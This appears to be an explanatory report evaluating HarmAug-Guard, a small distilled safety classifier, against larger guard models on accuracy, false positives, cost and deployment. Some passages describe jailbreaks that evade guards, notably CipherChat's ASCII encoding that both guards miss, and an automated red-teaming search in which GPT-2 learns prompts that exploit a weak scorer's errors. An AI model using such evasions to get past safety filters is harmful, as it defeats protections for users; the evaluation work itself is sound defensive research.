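The cost comparison uses only the WildGuardMix split, which makes the smallest students look better than they are. A 71-million-parameter DeBERTa trained with HarmAug gets an F1 of 0.703 on that split, matching the teacher, but only 0.432 on ToxicChat and an average of 0.644 over the four tests. Anyone who wants to use a model with fewer than 435 million parameters should therefore test it on real users' prompts first. The 184-million-parameter version does better, with an average F1 of 0.709 and an AUPRC of 0.809.

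Lee and colleagues report that the teacher and student models both detect several well-known jailbreak attacks, including GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to a request. Both models fail on CipherChat, which encodes the conversation as ASCII character codes. Before further training, each had an AUPRC below 0.5 on that test.

### An independent comparison

In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) tested the released HarmAug-Guard alongside three larger guards: Llama-Guard-3, Meta's newer 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, and Google's nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. Their comparison includes the false-positive rate, which is not one of Lee and colleagues' two measures.

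| Guard | JailbreakBench recall | JailbreakBench false positives | ToxicChat precision | ToxicChat recall | ToxicChat false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmAug-Guard | 98% | 27% | 46.7% | 81.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 98% | 23% | 46.3% | 48.9% | 4.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 87% | 14% | 37.2% | 51.6% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 51% | 20% | 74.4% | 56.3% | 1.5% |

JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. HarmAug-Guard and its teacher each caught 98 of the harmful requests. HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 27 of the harmless ones and the teacher flagged 23, a difference that may be due to chance. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 14 harmless requests but missed 13 harmful ones, so it appears to flag requests less readily. A different threshold might give HarmAug-Guard a similar balance, but the comparison tests each guard at only one setting.

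Guo and colleagues' ToxicChat results support the student's lead over its teacher. HarmAug-Guard caught 81.4% of the harmful messages and Llama-Guard-3 caught 48.9%, with almost identical precision. HarmAug-Guard's F1 was 0.594, a little below the 0.628 that Lee and colleagues report. The two F1 scores may not be directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues' results imply that about 7% of their messages were harmful. That rate matches the full ToxicChat collection rather than the smaller labelled subset, where 13% are harmful.

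ShieldGemma had the best F1 on ToxicChat, 0.641, and about a fifth as many false positives as HarmAug-Guard. But it missed half of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, so neither guard is better on both benchmarks.

Guo and colleagues also report that HarmAug-Guard recognised 84.7% of harmful HarmBench requests, compared with 74.5% for its teacher, Llama-Guard-3. This lead is less convincing because the requests were all harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. *GuardReasoner* also reports an F1 of 0.989 for Llama-Guard-3 on HarmBench prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 74.5% unless the two teams used different prompts or settings.

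### False alarms when harm is rare

Ordinary traffic contains far fewer harmful prompts than these benchmarks, which lowers precision. Suppose that 1% of an operator's prompts are harmful and that HarmAug-Guard keeps its ToxicChat rates. Its precision would then be

$$\frac{0.814 \times 0.01}{0.814 \times 0.01 + 0.072 \times 0.99} \approx 0.10,$$

so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. The same calculation for 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, gives these results for the four guards:

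| Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmAug-Guard | 81 | 713 | 10% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 49 | 436 | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52 | 673 | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 56 | 149 | 27% |

The student is no worse than its teacher in precision here and catches many more harmful prompts. But an operator who blocked every flagged prompt would refuse about one harmless request in fourteen, which most chatbot services would probably find unacceptable. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 7.2% to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be right at the same recall. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower recall, and neither paper reports by how much. Newer small guards may have lower false-positive rates. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 4.3% for a prompt guard with 0.8 billion parameters, though on a different mix of tests.

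These figures are only a rough guide to how the model would perform in a particular service. The ToxicChat messages come from a public demo, and users of a banking assistant or a homework helper would write different prompts. The false-positive rate could be much lower if conversations are mundane, and could approach the 27% measured on JailbreakBench if users have legitimate reasons to ask about drugs, weapons or computer security.

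An operator can measure the false positive rate with little work, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless and they only have to read the flagged messages. If the true rate is around 7%, a random sample of 1,000 messages gives an estimate accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure this way, because the same sample would contain only about ten harmful prompts.

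## What the small model costs to run and where it can be used

Lee and colleagues measured running costs by processing the whole WildGuardMix test split with three guard models on a rented A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

| Guard | Operations per token | Time per token | Peak memory | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 131.9 billion | 722 µs | 22.63 GB | $0.180 |
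| Llama-Guard-3 (teacher) | 124.0 billion | 173 µs | 28.82 GB | $0.083 |
| Student with HarmAug | 0.74 billion | 43 µs | 3.37 GB | $0.022 |
| Student as a share of teacher | 0.6% | 25.04% | 12% | 26% |

HarmAug's abstract reports that the student has less than 25% of the computational cost of the large guards. Compared with Llama-Guard-3, the student is below 25% on computation and memory but just misses that mark on time and money. Compared with WildGuard, it is below 25% on every measure. WildGuard is slow for its size because it writes out three answers. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 21 output tokens per verdict for WildGuard and 3 for Llama-Guard-3.

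The rental costs are for 1,766 conversations. Per million conversations, they come to about $12 for the student, $47 for its teacher, Llama-Guard-3, and $102 for WildGuard. Replacing Llama-Guard-3 with the student therefore saves about $35 per million, which only matters to a very large service. The memory saving is probably worth more, since the student can share a GPU with the chat model.

### Why time falls less than computation

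By the reported figures, the student, DeBERTa, does 0.6% of the computation of the teacher, Llama-Guard-3, but takes 25% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the computation figures. A common estimate is two operations per parameter per token, or about 16 billion per token for the eight-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher's reported figure is nearly eight times that, for unclear reasons, while the student's is close to the estimate for its size. If the estimate is right for both models, the student does about 5% of the teacher's computation.

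Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the way GPUs run small models. Layers run one after another, and each takes a fixed time to start, however little arithmetic it contains. DeBERTa-large has 24 layers and Llama-Guard-3 has 32, so the student avoids most of the arithmetic but only a quarter of the layers. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a large overhead of this kind for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters. On an H100, a newer Nvidia GPU, the guard took 22.2 milliseconds to process one more token of a single reply, and 23.7 milliseconds to do the same for 64 replies at once. An operator can use some of the GPU's idle capacity by scoring many messages together.

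DeBERTa also can't use FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. In attention, a model compares every token with the others. FlashAttention makes these comparisons in blocks, which avoids storing the full table of scores in the GPU's main memory. It supports standard attention, but DeBERTa uses "disentangled" attention, which treats a token's content and its relative position separately and adds up several sets of scores. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect that optimising DeBERTa's attention would reduce the delay further. They also thank a colleague for speeding up DeBERTa, so the ordinary code on their model card may run slower than the table suggests.

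### Whether it fits on a phone

The first argument for a small guard model was that phones have limited memory, but Lee and colleagues did not test one on a phone. The weights on their model card use 32 bits per parameter and take up 1.74 GB. Storing them in 16 bits would halve that, and 8 bits would halve it again, but neither the paper nor the model card reports the accuracy of a compressed version. The model also needs working memory. Its memory use peaked at 3.37 GB on the A100, though scoring one short message at a time should take less.

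The released file is probably too large for a phone with 6 GB of memory that also has to run the chat model. An 8-bit version might well fit. The delay on a phone is unknown, because timings on an A100 are a poor guide to speed on a phone's processor.

A smaller DeBERTa is another way to save memory. Lee and colleagues trained four sizes with HarmAug.

| Parameters | Of which embedding table | Peak memory on the A100 | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
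|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71M | 49M | 0.9 GB | 0.644 | 0.759 |
| 142M | 98M | 1.7 GB | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| 184M | 98M | 1.9 GB | 0.709 | 0.809 |
| 435M | 131M | 3.4 GB | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The 184-million-parameter version looks like the best compromise. It scores higher than the 142-million one on both F1 and AUPRC and needs only slightly more memory, because their embedding tables are the same size. Compared with the full-size student, it scores about 0.03 lower on each measure and uses 44% less memory. Its AUPRC is higher than that of the 435-million-parameter student trained without HarmAug (0.796), although its F1 is lower. The released classifier is the largest version, so anyone who wants a smaller one has to train it from the public code and data.

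### Scoring prompts in automated red-teaming

Lee and colleagues tested the student as the scorer in an automated red-teaming search. GPT-2 writes the prompts, the target chat model gives five replies to each, and the guard scores every reply. GPT-2's reward for a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x) = h(x)^{1/\beta} \, p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $h(x)$ is the geometric mean of the guard's five scores and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of the prompt under an earlier copy of GPT-2, which favours natural-sounding text. Training makes GPT-2 produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so that it keeps finding different ones instead of repeating the best. With $\beta = 0.1$, the guard's score counts to the tenth power. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the reward by more than 350, so the search depends heavily on small differences in the guard's scores.

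After training GPT-2 with each scorer, the team drew 1,024 prompts, collected five replies to each and used Llama-Guard-3 to judge the results. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between prompts.

| Scorer during the search | Parameters | Its own score | Llama-Guard-3's score | Diversity | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 8B | – | 0.99 | 0.65 | 17 h 23 min |
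| Student with HarmAug | 435M | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 9 h 8 min |
| HateBERT | 110M | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 8 h 32 min |
| RoBERTa-R4 | 125M | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 12 h 19 min |

The student cut the run time by 47%. If the guard's part of the run time fell to a quarter of what it was, as in the cost test, then writing prompts and sampling replies took a little over six hours, and no guard could make the run shorter than that. RoBERTa-R4, an older hate-speech classifier, is much smaller than the student but took three hours longer, so something besides the guard's size must also affect the run time. The 47% saving is therefore only a rough figure.

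HateBERT and RoBERTa-R4 show the danger of searching with a weak scorer. Both are better than chance on ordinary test sets, with an average AUPRC about twice that of random scores. But the search rewarded any text these classifiers scored highly, even when they were wrong, so GPT-2 learned to produce texts that they rated harmful and Llama-Guard-3 rated harmless. A developer watching only the scorer's own ratings would have thought all three small classifiers worked equally well. Good benchmark results are therefore not enough to show that a scorer is suitable for this kind of search, which can concentrate on the rare texts the scorer gets wrong.

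The student's own score of 0.83 is almost the same as the teacher's 0.82, so the search apparently found few errors that the teacher could detect. However, the student has probably learned some of the teacher's mistakes, which the teacher's score would not reveal. An independent guard or human readers would judge the prompts better. A developer could search with the student and then check the final prompts with a different large guard, which would add little time.

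### Updating the guard for a new jailbreak

In the second test, Lee and colleagues checked whether a small guard is easier to update. They chose CipherChat, the encoding attack that both the student and its teacher had missed, and trained each model for 200 steps on 25 encoded prompt-reply pairs. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They also mixed in WildGuardMix examples at every step to preserve the effects of earlier training.

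The student's AUPRC on CipherChat's encoded conversations rose from below 0.5 to above 0.9, averaged over five runs, and its AUPRC on WildGuardMix stayed above 0.8. Training the student took about half as long as training the teacher, which still did badly on CipherChat afterwards.

However, Lee and colleagues don't say whether they kept the training and test pairs separate. With eight examples per step, the student would have seen each of the 25 pairs dozens of times, so it may have memorised them. AUPRC also requires harmless examples, and they don't say which ones they used. If these were all plain text, the student could have scored well by flagging anything that looked encoded, including harmless lists of numbers. The experiment supports the claim that a small guard is quicker to retrain, but not that 25 examples are enough to teach it to recognise a new kind of jailbreak.

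The teacher's failure is also odd, since a model with eight billion parameters should be able to memorise 25 examples. Both models were trained with the same learning rate and number of steps, which may not have suited the larger one.

An operator who repeats this kind of update should reserve encoded prompts on different subjects for testing, and add harmless encoded text to both the training and test data.

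### Using the released classifier

HarmAug-Guard returns one probability of harm without naming a category, so an operator can't use it to send messages about self-harm to a support page while blocking messages about weapons. It takes a prompt with or without a reply, but not earlier turns of the conversation, so it may miss harm that builds up over several messages.

Mozilla.ai supports the classifier in any-guardrail, a software library that gives different guards a common interface. According to *HarmAug-Guard*, the library's documentation page, the result contains the score, a pass-or-fail verdict and a "categories" field whose only entries are "safe" and "unsafe". The library accepts one text at a time, so operators must call the model directly to score messages in batches. The page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

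Mozilla.ai's tests suggest that HarmAug-Guard is a poor detector of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text to take over an application built on a language model. It detected 31% of the attempts in a collection called Gandalf, and its F1 scores on two other collections were 0.39 and 0.17. This is unsurprising, because HarmAug trains the classifier to recognise harmful subjects, and an injected instruction can look harmless.

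The model card gives no maximum input length, and its example code doesn't shorten long texts. DeBERTa-v3 was trained on passages of up to 512 tokens, so scores for much longer texts are doubtful until tested. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on a guard for prompts, describes splitting a long text into overlapping windows, scoring each one and flagging the whole text if any window is unsafe. This takes more time and raises the false-positive rate. At HarmAug-Guard's false-positive rate of 7.2% on ToxicChat, four windows with independent errors would flag about 26% of harmless texts, so a long text needs a higher threshold.

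The model card lists no languages either, but English is the only safe assumption, because WildGuardMix is entirely in English and Lee and colleagues gave Gemma its instructions in English. Translating the synthetic prompts to add languages could make the guard flag harmless text in those languages, because nearly all of the prompts are meant to be harmful. When the Astroware team translated only the harmful half of its training data, the guard learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. A builder would therefore need to translate a similar number of harmless prompts too.

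### Alternatives in late 2026

Several newer guards are nearly as small. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. Astroware AI makes two guards with 0.8 billion parameters each, HaloGuard 1.0 for prompts and HaloGuard 2.0 for replies.

| Guard | Parameters | What it judges | Output | Languages in training |
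|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmAug-Guard | 0.4B | prompts, replies | one score | English |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.6B | prompts, replies | safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | 119 supported |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8B | prompts | verdict with a category | 46 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8B | replies as they appear | a score at every token | English |

Qwen3Guard labels some cases "controversial", and an operator can choose to treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The choice has a large effect on the F1 score for prompts alone, given here on a 100-point scale.

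| Test | Qwen3Guard-0.6B, strict | Qwen3Guard-0.6B, loose | HaloGuard 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| ToxicChat | 65.1 | 77.7 | 83.5 |
| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.9 | 86.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 96.1 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.7 | 85.1 | 95.9 |

The Qwen team reports an average of 88.1, calculated by picking the better mode for each test. An operator has to choose one mode in advance, and either mode averages about 85. HaloGuard 1.0 averages 90.9.

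HarmAug-Guard's scores don't belong in this table because they aren't directly comparable with the others. Lee and colleagues included replies when they tested on HarmBench and WildGuardMix, and results differ between papers even when the test has the same name. WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat is 65.5 in Lee and colleagues' paper and 70.8 in the Qwen team's. A five-point difference between two guards from different papers may therefore not reflect a real difference in performance. Anyone choosing between these models should run them all on the same sample of their own traffic.

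A guard model with fewer parameters isn't always faster. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-0.6B takes 33 milliseconds per input and the larger Llama-Guard-3 takes 29, because the smaller model generates about four times as many tokens. HarmAug-Guard generates no tokens, so it may well be faster than Qwen3Guard, but no published test has compared their speeds.

Operators also need to check how well a guard model handles their users' languages. In Astroware's own evaluation, HaloGuard 1.0 wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 4.3% in English. An operator in India could hardly use it at that setting except for English prompts.

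HaloGuard 2.0 averages an F1 of 83.6 on six tests of classifying replies, and Qwen3Guard-0.6B in strict mode averages 81.3 on tests with the same names. The HaloGuard figure is probably somewhat too high, because the Astroware team chose the guard's thresholds on those six tests and wrote its corrective training examples after studying its errors on them. Choosing the thresholds on half of the data and testing on the other half lowered the average only to 83.3, but this check doesn't correct for the training examples. HaloGuard 2.0 has a clearer advantage in being able to stop a harmful reply partway through, while HarmAug-Guard has to wait for the full reply or start again from the beginning at each check.

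An operator can also combine a small guard with a large one. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), several of whom also wrote HarmAug, trained a router that sends only difficult cases to the large guard. The small guard was Llama-Guard-3-1B, which has one billion parameters, and the large one was the usual eight-billion-parameter version. The router uses the small guard's internal representation of the text to predict whether the small guard is wrong and the large one right.

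On the WildGuardMix test, the small guard's F1 was 0.670 and the large guard's was 0.705. A perfect router, which decides which cases to send to the large guard, would reach 0.810 while sending it only 5% of them. It would beat both guards because they make different mistakes, but 0.810 is a ceiling because a perfect router needs to know the correct answers in advance. The real router roughly matched the large guard's F1 with less delay. Its F1 for finding the difficult cases, averaged over six tests, was only 0.50, though a simple rule that sent the large guard every case where the small guard was unsure scored 0.35.

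Nobody has published a test of this arrangement with HarmAug-Guard as the small model. At the rental costs above, sending 20% of conversations to Llama-Guard-3 would cost about $22 per million, less than half the cost of using Llama-Guard-3 for everything. But both models would have to stay in memory, which rules out phones. Llama-Guard-3 may also be a poor choice for the large model, since it does worse than HarmAug-Guard on ToxicChat and shares many of its training labels. A large guard from another developer would be more likely to correct HarmAug-Guard's mistakes.
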